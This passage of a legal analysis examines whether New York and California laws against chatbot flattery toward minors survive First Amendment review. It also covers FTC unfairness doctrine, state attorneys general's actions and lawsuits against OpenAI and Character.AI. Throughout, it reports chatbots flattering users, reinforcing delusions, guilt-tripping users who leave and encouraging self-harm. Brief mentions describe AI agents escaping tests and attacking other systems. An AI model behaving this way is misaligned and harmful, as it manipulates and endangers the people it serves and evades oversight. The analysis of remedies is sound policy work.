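Courts are most suspicious of laws that favour one viewpoint over another. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, meaning attempts to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. The Supreme Court held that the ban, as applied to her talk therapy, regulated speech by viewpoint, because she could affirm a young client's identity but not help the client try to change it. The Court found that the lower courts had used too lenient a test.

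This decision makes S9051B harder to defend. The court applied demanding scrutiny to Colorado's law even though it, too, protected minors and governed a licensed profession, which states have long regulated more closely than software.

The flattery clause has a similar imbalance. A chatbot in New York may tell a 15-year-old that her poem is dreadful, but telling her that it is wonderful risks a penalty. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court rejected a federal rule against registering disparaging trademarks, and the justices treated it as viewpoint discrimination because positive trademarks were still allowed. New York has done roughly the reverse by restricting praise and allowing criticism. The state could reply that flattery means insincere or excessive praise, so a chatbot remains free to praise a good poem, though this argument would be stronger if the law defined flattery that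 way.

*Chiles* involved a human with her own views, so a court that accepts Barrett's doubts could distinguish it. Companies will cite it anyway. NetChoice (2026), in its challenge to a Minnesota law on social media warnings, already quotes the statement in *Chiles* that no official may "command our tongues or silence our voices".

### What may a state keep from minors?

States have more power over sexual material for minors than over other speech. *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968) upheld the conviction of a shopkeeper who sold two "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old. The magazines were legal to sell to adults, but the Supreme Court let the state define obscenity more broadly for minors. It required only a rational basis for the law, which is far easier for a state to show than what strict or intermediate scrutiny requires.

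California tried to extend that power to violence, but in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. The majority applied strict scrutiny and denied that states have a "free-floating power" to restrict the ideas that reach children. Two other justices voted against the law because they thought it was too vague. NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), filed against a Georgia social media law, relies on *Brown*'s statement that minors have "a significant measure" of First Amendment protection.

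*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) then helped the states. Texas required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The Court upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that Texas could keep this material from minors, that checking ages is an ordinary way to do so, and that the law therefore burdened adults only incidentally.

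*Paxton* depends on a state's existing power to keep the material from minors. If minors have a right to read flattery, as they have a right to play violent video games, the state can't justify age checks by saying they keep flattery from minors. Praise for a history essay is very different from pornography, and the United States has no tradition of banning such praise for children. The same is true of opinions. A 17-year-old who asks a chatbot for an opinion on a bill in Congress is asking about politics, which the First Amendment protects most strongly.

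The America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) reads *Paxton* more broadly. It argues that if a state may restrict a product or service in the real world, it may also restrict the digital counterpart, and that this power extends well beyond obscenity. But the closest counterparts to a flattering chatbot are tutors, coaches and friends, and no state fines them for flattery.

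The Assembly committee made a similar argument for the June version of SB 1119. It said the bill generally covered "abhorrent" content that would probably lead to criminal or civil liability if an adult said it to a child. This is a good defence of the clauses on self-harm and sexual abuse, but it doesn't work for flattery, because an adult who overpraises a child's homework has done nothing illegal.

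### Would the evidence be strong enough?

A state might still win under strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court has long accepted that protecting children's psychological well-being is a compelling interest. In *Brown*, however, it also wanted proof that violent games caused harm, and California had only studies showing a correlation.

New York would have better evidence than that, since Cheng et al. and Ibrahim et al. ran randomised experiments with sycophantic chatbots. But the participants were adults, and most of the effects were modest. A challenger would argue that the state had restricted what minors can read because of effects found in adults.

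The state would also have to show that less restrictive measures would not work. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the technology think tank ITIF, recommends parental controls and an optional device signal that marks the user as a child. It advises legislators not to restrict content, check every user's age or "scapegoat sycophancy". A company's lawyers could present each of the report's recommendations as a less restrictive alternative.

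Given Cheng and colleagues' results, New York could easily dismiss one alternative, a notice that the user is talking to AI. Parental controls are harder to dismiss, although parents can't turn off a model's tendency to agree with users unless the operator provides a setting for it.

### Notices, age checks and vague words

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts generally allow states to require companies to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their products, under *Zauderer*, a 1985 decision on lawyers' advertising. A notice saying "You are talking to an AI" seems to qualify. FIRE, a free-speech group, nevertheless objects to New York's AI notices and to proposals that would punish misleading or harmful chatbot output.

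Warnings about mental health are more vulnerable because companies dispute their accuracy. In 2025, a federal judge blocked Colorado's requirement for social media warnings to minors, and the state has appealed. NetChoice is also challenging warning laws in Minnesota, California (Bilyk, *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*, 2026) and New York, where it sued on November 13, 2026 (EconoTimes, *NetChoice Challenges New York’s Social Media Warning Law Before 2027 Start*, 2026). If NetChoice wins, a notice stating that chatbots harm teenagers would be vulnerable, but plain notices that a chatbot is AI should still be fairly safe.

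Age checks burden adults, who have a full right to hear flattery and opinions. S9051B's checks resemble the card that addressees in *Lamont* had to return to receive their mail, although the state could cite the law's privacy safeguards. California's device signal is easier to defend than its website checks because it requires almost nothing of adults.

Vagueness is a separate objection, based on due process as well as free speech. A law must tell people what it forbids and must not leave officials free to punish whomever they like. In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that barred groups on the sidewalk from behaving in a way "annoying" to passers-by, because different things annoy different people. The term "flattery," which S9051B leaves undefined, has the same problem.

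New York's attorney general could fix much of this by regulation before a court rules. SB 1119's wording on flattery is also loose, but its reasonable-measures standard makes that less risky for operators.

### How have earlier child-safety laws fared?

Courts have blocked many laws about children's use of social media, but states have started to win more often. NetChoice won a permanent block on one Arkansas law in March 2025 and a preliminary injunction against another that December. A preliminary injunction stops a state from enforcing a law while the case continues. The challenger must generally show that it is likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and the judge also weighs the interests of both sides and the public.

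Rules about access have a mixed record in court. In June 2026, a federal judge blocked Nebraska's age checks and parental-consent rules but left in place a required dashboard for parents to monitor a child's account (MediaPost, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*, 2026). The same month, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Ohio on its parental-consent law. Masnick and Gellis of the technology blog Techdirt called that ruling a victory for moral panic and said that *Paxton* was spreading beyond pornography, as they had warned.

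Ohio's win may help other states less than it appears to. According to a NetChoice filing summarised in MLex's *NetChoice says Ohio decision on social media law doesn't support defense* (2026), all three judges agreed that the consent rule triggers First Amendment scrutiny, and two thought that singling out websites by their news content called for strict scrutiny. NetChoice wrote this account to win another case. But if it is accurate, even a court that sides with a state on children's access may be hostile to a rule defined by content.

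Judges have reached opposite results on two nearly identical time limits. Virginia limited users under 16 to one hour a day on social media by default, and a judge blocked the limit on February 27, 2026, less than two months after it took effect (Kalau (2026), in *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). California's SB 976 caps a minor's default feed at one hour a day, and Davila let it stand. Courts could therefore uphold or block SB 1119's default time limits. It helps California that Davila sits there, although his ruling doesn't bind other judges.

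A duty to assess and reduce risks can also fail in court. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in California, ruled against a central part of the state's Age-Appropriate Design Code. It required companies to report on whether their services might expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce that risk. The court thought this turned companies into censors for the state. SB 1119 also requires risk assessments, but they cover what the company's own product does to children, which is closer to ordinary safety testing. Vermont's version of the code, which includes a duty of care, takes effect in January 2027. NetChoice sued over it in November, arguing that the law doesn't define its age-assurance standard and will push websites to collect sensitive data from every user (Sugue (2026), in *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*).

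### The closest case about AI

The closest thing to a challenge against a chatbot statute is a July 2026 lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI to stop Minnesota's ban on AI tools that "nudify" people in photographs. Masnick and Gellis detested the tools but thought the law "ridiculously overbroad". A federal judge refused to block the law, finding that the balance of interests heavily favoured the state (Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*).

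The ruling is a weak guide to how courts would treat laws against flattery, because it concerned fake nude images, which injure identifiable people in a way that compliments don't. But a challenger can also lose for practical reasons such as delay. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticised the judge for holding xAI's delay of almost three months against it when he considered irreparable harm. Anyone who wants to block S9051B before it takes effect on January 1 now has good reason to sue soon.

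NetChoice is the most likely challenger, which could be awkward for OpenAI because it urged Newsom to sign SB 1119. Biometric Update's *NetChoice keeps suing, states keep legislating in age check tug of war* lists OpenAI among the companies for which NetChoice fights age-assurance laws. A trade association can challenge a law that one of its members praised, and that member need not be a plaintiff. New York's law is the more attractive target because its wording is broader and its penalties are higher.

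NetChoice has already challenged the SAFE for Kids Act, whose age-assurance methods S9051B borrows (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). If a court blocked those methods, S9051B would still operate under its interim standard for age checks. But if the court ruled that age checks violate adults' rights, NetChoice could use that ruling to challenge the interim standard too.

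### The New York and California clauses

The table gives predictions for the main provisions, assuming a court finds that the First Amendment protects chatbot replies, through either the company's rights or the users'. If the court finds no such protection, nearly all the provisions should survive a free-speech challenge, though vagueness would remain a problem.

| Provision | Likely test | Prediction |
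|---|---|---|
| New York: flattery or sycophancy | Strict scrutiny, plus vagueness | Probably fails without a narrower definition |
| New York: personal opinions | Strict scrutiny | Probably fails, at least for opinions that users ask for |
| New York: use of old personal information | Intermediate scrutiny | Probably survives |
| California: reasonable measures against excessive praise | Strict or intermediate scrutiny | Uncertain |
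| California: reasonable measures against claiming to be human | Lenient, if courts treat the claim as misleading commercial speech | Probably survives |
| California: default time limits | Intermediate scrutiny | Uncertain |

New York's best defence of the opinion clause is that it prevents deception. A program has no personal opinions, so one that claims to have them may mislead a child about what it is. This argument works well for emotional appeals such as "I'm hurt that you're leaving", but less well for "I think your second paragraph needs work", which few 16-year-olds would take as proof that the chatbot is a person. Because the clause covers opinions even when the user asks for them, it also restricts teenagers who know they are talking to software.

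California has a better chance because SB 1119 imposes a duty to take reasonable measures, while New York's text penalises the feature itself. A prosecutor in California would have to show that the operator failed to take sensible precautions, so the case would be partly about training and testing. This requirement of fault loosely resembles one in libel law. Since 1974, a state generally hasn't been able to make a publisher pay for a false statement about someone unless the publisher was at least careless.

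The duty still raises the problem of content. Operators must take measures against *excessive praise*, and somebody has to read the replies to decide whether those measures were reasonable. A court could see this as product safety or as indirect censorship. Since the flattery clause is one of fourteen, a judge might also hesitate to block the whole list because of it.

*Moody* makes that hesitation more likely. It requires anyone challenging a whole law before it is enforced to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, which is hard to do. Masnick and Gellis describe how Judge Robert Hinkle, who is hearing the Florida half of *Moody*, found that state's law "literally impossible" to obey but still refused in June 2026 to decide the case without a trial. A sensible challenger would therefore target individual clauses. S9051B makes this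 easy because the rest of the law remains if a court strikes one clause. New York could end up with a functioning child-safety law that bans sexual content and limits memory but no longer mentions sycophancy.

### Would a rule covering adults be safer?

A state that banned chatbot flattery for users of every age would not need age checks. This would remove one of the most successful objections to child-safety laws, which is that people have to show their face or an ID to access speech.

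A state would have a much weaker reason to ban chatbots from flattering adults than from flattering minors. Judges readily accept that a state may protect a 13-year-old from emotional pressure, but they are reluctant to let it protect competent adults from words those adults want to read. Ibrahim and colleagues found that many adults do want flattering replies. An adult's right to choose a flattering companion is at least as strong as a minor's, so a flattery ban that failed for minors would almost certainly fail for adults.

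The child framing therefore strengthens the state's interest but makes the law more vulnerable over age checks. Overall, it probably makes a ban on flattery somewhat more likely to survive in court, though the ban could still be struck down. A rule against false agreement might gain less from the child framing, because adults don't choose to be misinformed either. But such a rule would revive the objection to AB 1064 about arbiters of fact, and the First Amendment often protects false statements too.

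Whether a defeat for S9051B damaged general rules would depend on the judge's reasons:

- **Vagueness:** Legislators could write a definition and try again, for minors or for everyone.
- **Burdensome age checks:** General rules would be unharmed, and might look better by comparison.
- **Weak evidence about minors:** A state defending a general rule could still use the experiments on adults.
- **A content-based ban on protected speech:** Every later rule against flattery would face the same objection, and one for adults would have less to say in reply.

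A win in court may support rules only for minors, while a loss would apply to users of every age. If a judge upheld the flattery clause because children need special protection, the ruling would not decide whether the same rule could protect adults. Only a ruling like Davila's, that a reply built to please is a product's output rather than a message, would carry over to adults too. States are likely to make both arguments, and judges often prefer the narrower one.

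A district judge's decision wouldn't bind other courts, but an appeals court's would bind the federal courts in its circuit, and a Supreme Court decision would bind the whole country. Legislators can limit the danger by putting the rules most likely to survive, such as limits on memory or on training for engagement, in separate sections that don't depend on the word "flattery". New York has done this for memory, but neither state has a rule about the training signal.

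## Can consumer-protection law reach manipulation of users of any age?

A state can act against a manipulative chatbot without a chatbot-specific law. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and every state has a similar law. These laws protect adults as well as children, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law, and the state attorneys general could use them against chatbots that flatter, mislead or pressure adults. They have begun to do so, although they usually mention children first.

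### Deception and unfairness

Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a company deceives consumers if its statements or omissions are likely to mislead people acting reasonably and to affect their choices. The company doesn't have to intend to mislead anyone. If it aims a product at children, the FTC asks how a reasonable child would understand the message. A chatbot company might deceive users through its advertising ("safe for teenagers") or, arguably, through the chatbot's own words ("I'll be hurt if you go").

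Unfairness doesn't require a false statement. Since 1994, the Act has required the FTC to show three things about an unfair practice:

- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury

### A guilty goodbye

Suppose a 13-year-old girl and a 40-year-old man both use a companion app every night, and it answers every goodbye with "You're leaving already? I'll be miserable until you come back." De Freitas and colleagues found that several real apps often reply in manipulative ways like this.

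The FTC would start with injury. Under its policy since 1980, injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety, and emotional distress alone is ordinarily not enough. A minute of guilt would therefore not count for either user. The girl's case becomes much stronger if the pleas keep her up past midnight on school nights, because lost sleep affects her health. The man may lose sleep too, but a financial loss would be easier to prove. The FTC can add up small losses across many people. If the app also pleads with people who try to cancel a $10 monthly subscription, and 5,000 of them stay an extra month as a result, together they lose $50,000.

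Next, the FTC would ask whether users could have avoided the injury. The man can close the app, but a 13-year-old may not recognise the plea as a technique, and her parents probably never see it. A federal court accepted a similar argument in 2016, when it held Amazon liable for in-app charges that children had run up, because parents had no good reason to expect them.

The FTC could argue that some adults are less free to leave than others. Its 1980 policy says that undue influence over highly susceptible people can be an unfair practice, such as selling fake cures to cancer patients. The policy might cover an app that uses its strongest pleas to stay on its loneliest customers, but it would be harder to apply to an app that uses the same pleas on everyone.

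The users' ages make little difference to the last part of the test. Making users feel guilty at bedtime benefits only the company, and one companion app in De Freitas and colleagues' study operated without doing it. So the practice is probably unfair to the girl if the FTC can document her lost sleep. Whether it is unfair to the man is uncertain unless he also lost money.

An adult can tell when a chatbot is begging, but Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that adults may not notice when it is being too agreeable. People of any age can't easily avoid an injury they don't notice, so this part of the test may be easier to meet for sycophancy than for appeals to guilt.

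The benefits are harder to dismiss because many people like agreeable chatbots. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted him when she announced a lawsuit against the company and replied, "we refuse to accept that" (Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). But a court applying the unfairness test would have to weigh those benefits.

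### The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots

In September 2025, the FTC voted 3–0 to order Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure and limit the harm their chatbots may do to children and teenagers. The agency used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it carry out broad studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose. The companies had to answer within 45 days, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*.

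Several of the FTC's questions apply to users of any age. They cover how the companies make money from engagement, generate replies, develop and approve characters, and test for harm before and after release. Honest answers would probably reveal a lot about sycophancy towards adults. But the FTC repeatedly referred to minors in its announcement, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, presented the study as a way to protect children while keeping the United States ahead in AI.

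The FTC appears to have published no findings by early December 2026, which isn't unusually slow for this kind of study. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. On the same schedule, a chatbot report would come out in 2029 and describe models no longer in use.

A separate FTC investigation could move faster. The agency confirmed on September 30, 2026, that it was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) says the investigation began that summer. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by ABC and CBS, says that it concerns unfair or deceptive acts and that the FTC has not disclosed which ones. CBS News mentioned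 AI agents that had escaped tests and attacked other systems, so the investigation may not concern sycophancy at all.

In July, the FTC also asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about alleged political bias in chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). The agency has not proposed a similar statement on sycophancy, but if it thinks consumer law covers politically slanted answers, it would struggle to argue that sycophantic ones are outside its powers.

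### The attorneys general's letter

State attorneys general also started with children. In August 2025, 44 of them warned AI companies about chatbots that had sexual conversations with minors (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids*, 2025). Their next letter, sent to 13 companies and dated December 9, was much broader. It was signed by 42 attorneys general, including those of the District of Columbia and American Samoa (42 Attorneys General, 2025).

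The December letter is mostly about the public as a whole. Its list of tragedies begins with the deaths of a 76-year-old and a 35-year-old and mentions teenagers only later. The attorneys general wrote that sycophantic and delusional outputs had also harmed people "without prior vulnerabilities".

The letter defines a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead. A chatbot produces one when it agrees with a student who wrongly says that America entered the First World War in 1915, even if it never flatters the student. The letter therefore covers the false agreement that California's enacted rule on flattery misses. But the definition also includes every ordinary factual error, so no company could fully comply.

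The attorneys general said the companies might be breaking laws that require warnings, prohibit defective products, ban unfair or deceptive practices, or protect children's privacy. Only the privacy laws depend on the user's age. Their claim that sycophantic outputs are dark patterns is weaker. They supported it with a research benchmark, not a court decision, and a judge may doubt that a sentence in a conversation is a "user interface", as California's definition of a dark pattern requires.

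Of the letter's 16 requests, only two are mainly about children. Among other things, the attorneys general asked companies to:

- train the people who rate answers in the company's policies on sycophancy
- test models for harmful sycophancy before release and publish the results
- recall a product if the company cannot stem dangerous outputs
- name the executives responsible and tie performance measures to safety
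- keep decisions about model safety separate from revenue
- tell users if they have been exposed to potentially harmful sycophancy

These requests address sycophancy more directly than most of the new state laws do. Training raters addresses one of its sources, and a pre-release test might have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI's withdrawal of that update was in effect a recall. The attorneys general asked for commitments by January 16, 2026, but the letter is not binding, and they could compel a company that refused only by suing it.

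Politicians also went back to treating the letter as a child-safety document. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird's office announced it under the title *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). In California, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 1119, a children's bill, quoted the letter's argument about dark patterns as support, although that argument applied to everyone.

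### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by disputing OpenAI's web page for parents, but many of its claims are about users in general. According to ArcaMax, a news syndicator, the state alleges that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to agree with people because longer conversations produce more data and paying subscribers. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying that users have lost critical thinking skills and that minors have become addicted.

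Eight more states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They coordinated but filed separately in their own courts, so eight judges applying eight different laws could reach different results. The claims about children and about the wider public overlap, but they allege different wrongs:

| | Children | Adults and the wider public |
|---|---|---|
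| ChatGPT's alleged behaviour | Encouraged suicide; drew personal information from teenagers and sometimes discouraged them from telling parents | Reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence |
| OpenAI's alleged wrong | Failed to warn or restrict minors, and misled their parents | Made ChatGPT too agreeable and falsely compassionate, while misleading the public about its safety and testing |
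| Main laws | General consumer law, plus a children's design code in Nebraska | General consumer law |

Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) attributes the claim about teenagers' personal information to Arizona. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, describes ChatGPT as "designed to be overly agreeable", according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). The states treat sycophancy mainly as a way of winning trust. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports the allegation that the chatbot's agreeable manner encouraged people to rely on it and keep talking.

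The states also raise issues that have little to do with children or flattery. They accuse OpenAI of creating rogue agents that hacked other companies, and some want courts to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections. Most of this reply addresses the claims about children, and it does little to address an adult's claim that ChatGPT encouraged a delusion.

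### Why the states accuse OpenAI of deception

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article from the newsletter Platformer, calls New Mexico's case against Meta the template for the states' cases against OpenAI, and says these may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product. The New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they weren't. In August 2026 a judge added $567 million.

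A deception claim avoids much of the First Amendment trouble that New York's flattery ban faces. The state is objecting to OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT, not to ChatGPT's replies, and the Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. The state also doesn't have to decide how much praise an essay deserves. An unfairness claim about the replies themselves would be more open to a First Amendment challenge, since OpenAI is likely to argue that they are protected speech.

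The claim is also somewhat easier to prove than one in a private injury suit. In most states, an attorney general doesn't have to show that a particular person relied on a misleading statement and was harmed as a result. OpenAI's likely argument that people were in crisis before they opened ChatGPT is therefore less of an obstacle, although it could still affect the penalty.

The states still have to identify specific statements and show that they were misleading when OpenAI made them. OpenAI admitted GPT-4o's sycophancy within days, which helps the states prove that the fault existed but makes it harder for them to argue that the company hid it. Fortune notes that the allegations may all predate ChatGPT for Teens. The states replied that it was far from clear that the current version was any safer.

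The biggest weakness of deception claims is that a company can stop deceiving people without improving its product. If OpenAI clearly told users that ChatGPT sometimes agrees with them when they are wrong, a deception claim about sycophancy would be much weaker, but ChatGPT would be just as sycophantic. Such claims may also penalize companies for publishing their rules. A state could present the rule against sycophancy in OpenAI's Model Spec as a promise that the company broke, but it couldn't make that argument against a rival that had published no such rule.

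### Have children opened the door for adults?

In little more than a year, some attorneys general went from writing letters about children to suing on behalf of deceived adults as well. Concern for child safety probably helped, because it gave officials from both parties an uncontroversial reason to examine chatbots. But they already had the power to protect adults, and the GPT-4o update and several adult deaths might have led them to use it anyway.

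States have also acted over rogue agents, a concern unrelated to children. In August 2026, Iowa led 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

A narrower group of attorneys general has been willing to sue than to sign a letter. Of the eight who sued in October, all but Arizona's are Republicans. The others may still be interested, since Platformer reports that 42 states, led by New York, are investigating OpenAI's product safety and privacy.

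Republican support is useful because President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, as Levy notes. A deception case lets an official who favours AI act without asking for new regulation. Hilgers said the United States must win the AI race but that companies "cannot deceive or misinform customers". Kris Kobach of Kansas argued that attorneys general could act while Congress deliberated (Carolino, 2026, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*). Both arguments apply to customers of any age.

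### What a court could order

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of getting refunds through the courts. It usually obtains an order to stop, then seeks penalties if the company violates it. But the FTC can seek penalties immediately for violations of the federal rule on the online privacy of children under 13, which gives it a practical reason to prefer children's cases. State attorneys general can often seek penalties for a first violation, whatever the victim's age.

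A state that wins a large judgment against a chatbot company may collect very little of it if the company is bankrupt. Brinsa says in a blog post, *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, that Character.AI is in bankruptcy and that a bidder has offered $10 million for a package that includes its app and users' chat histories.

Orders to change a chatbot raise a different problem, because they have to be specific. In 2018, a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that told the medical laboratory LabMD to maintain reasonable data security, because the order didn't explain what the company had to do. An order to "reduce sycophancy" could fail for the same reason. The measures in the attorneys general's letter are better suited to an order, because a judge can check whether a company ran a specified test before release or named a responsible executive.

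Even a successful case may not protect adults. Meta agreed in August to a settlement of up to $18 billion that resolved claims from nearly every state, and the changes it promised were child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI could similarly offer to strengthen ChatGPT's teenage tier. In October, Common Sense Media found that some of that tier's protections didn't work as intended and urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until they did. If a court ordered that restriction, adults would keep the same chatbot. They would benefit only if the states insisted on a remedy for the model that adults and teenagers share, such as a published sycophancy test before each release.

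## Can courts treat sycophancy as a product defect?

Families and injured users can sue a chatbot company without waiting for an attorney general. Most of these suits rely on product liability, the law that makes a manufacturer pay when a defective product injures someone. Both adults and children can bring these claims, so a successful one about sycophancy could push a company to change the model that both groups use. Judges have let some claims proceed, but no court appears to have held a trial on whether a chatbot's sycophancy is a defect.

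To win a design-defect case, the plaintiff has to show that the chatbot is a product, that its design is defective, and that the defect caused an injury. Many states also require proof that the company could have used a safer design. Strict liability doesn't require proof that the company was careless, but most plaintiffs add a separate negligence claim, which does.

### The cases so far

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that Character.AI's design had drawn him into a harmful dependence on its characters. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), the company implied in its motion to dismiss that the user was responsible for the conversations.

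Judge Anne Conway let the design-defect claim proceed in the May 2025 ruling that left the speech question open. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway made no finding about what caused Sewell's death. She refused to allow an early appeal that July, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). In January 2026 Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

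Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, they claim that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him dangerous information, and that the lack of effective safeguards was a design defect. OpenAI denies liability.

Seven more lawsuits followed on November 6, 2025, and six of them concern adults. Hannah Madden, 32, Allan Brooks, 48, and Jacob Irwin, 30, allege that ChatGPT caused them to have delusions. The other four cases concern people who died, including 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey and 23-year-old Zane Shamblin. Shamblin's parents allege that he first used ChatGPT for homework and that it later encouraged him to isolate himself, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

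Judge Stephen Murphy grouped these cases with Raine's and four others so that one judge could manage the shared evidence and motions (Superior Court of California (2026), in *Order Re*). The plaintiffs' lawyers had listed "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions" among the features they say fostered dependence. In July, lawyers told the court that the number of suits, then about two dozen, could soon double (Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). OpenAI faced five new private suits in one week in October, besides the eight from states (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). By December 1, the San Francisco group had grown to 33 cases, but no trial date appears to be public.

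Federal judge Richard Seeborg is hearing a related case over Stein-Erik Soelberg, an adult who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 Seeborg rejected OpenAI's argument that a parallel state-court case should end this one.

| Case | Alleged | Admitted | Decided |
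|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Character.AI's design contributed to a 14-year-old's death | No public admission of liability | The design-defect claim could proceed; the parties then settled |
| Raine | ChatGPT validated a 16-year-old's suicidal thoughts | OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death | Nothing about whether ChatGPT was defective |
| Seven suits of November 2025 | ChatGPT caused delusions or suicide in six adults and a 17-year-old | OpenAI has admitted that one GPT-4o update was sycophantic, but not liability | One judge should manage the cases together |
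| Soelberg's estate | ChatGPT fed an adult's delusions | No public admission of liability | The case can continue alongside the state one |

OpenAI's admission about GPT-4o gives the plaintiffs good evidence of how sycophancy can arise and of what OpenAI knew by the end of April 2025. But it doesn't prove that the version Adam Raine or Shamblin used was as sycophantic as the update OpenAI withdrew. Raine died on April 11, two weeks before that update was released, and Shamblin died in July, almost three months after it was withdrawn.

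### Is a chatbot a product?

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, which is how courts have usually seen software. Conway disagreed because Garcia blamed the app's design for the harm, as McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) notes that her ruling treats the app as a product only where the defect lies in its design, and not in the ideas and expression in the conversations.

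This limit makes it harder to treat sycophancy as a product defect, because sycophancy consists of things a chatbot says. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what to eat. A federal appeals court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book. A chatbot that wrongly tells a boy he can safely mix bleach with vinegar seems very similar to that encyclopedia.

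The plaintiffs' best reply is that the encyclopedia gave every reader the same wrong answer, whereas the company's training made a sycophantic chatbot adjust its answers to agree with what each user already believes. The distinction seems sound, but it means plaintiffs should challenge the training rather than a particular sentence the chatbot produced.

OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in the San Francisco cases, according to the National Law Review. The article also cites two conflicting 2023 rulings in California. A state judge found Facebook more like a service than a product, while a federal judge examined each of the platforms' functions separately. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, treats Conway's ruling as extending the function-by-function approach to AI. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* points out that a jury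 has more recently applied product-liability logic to an algorithm's design.

The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that whether ChatGPT is a product was still a central question for Judge Ethan Schulman, who now has the coordinated cases. If OpenAI wins on this question, the strict-liability claims fail, but the plaintiffs can still argue negligence, because service providers must also take reasonable care.

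### When is agreement a defect?

Plaintiffs in California can use either of two tests to show that a product's design is defective. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes how Raine's parents make this argument. Most people would presumably not expect a homework helper to endorse a teenager's despair.

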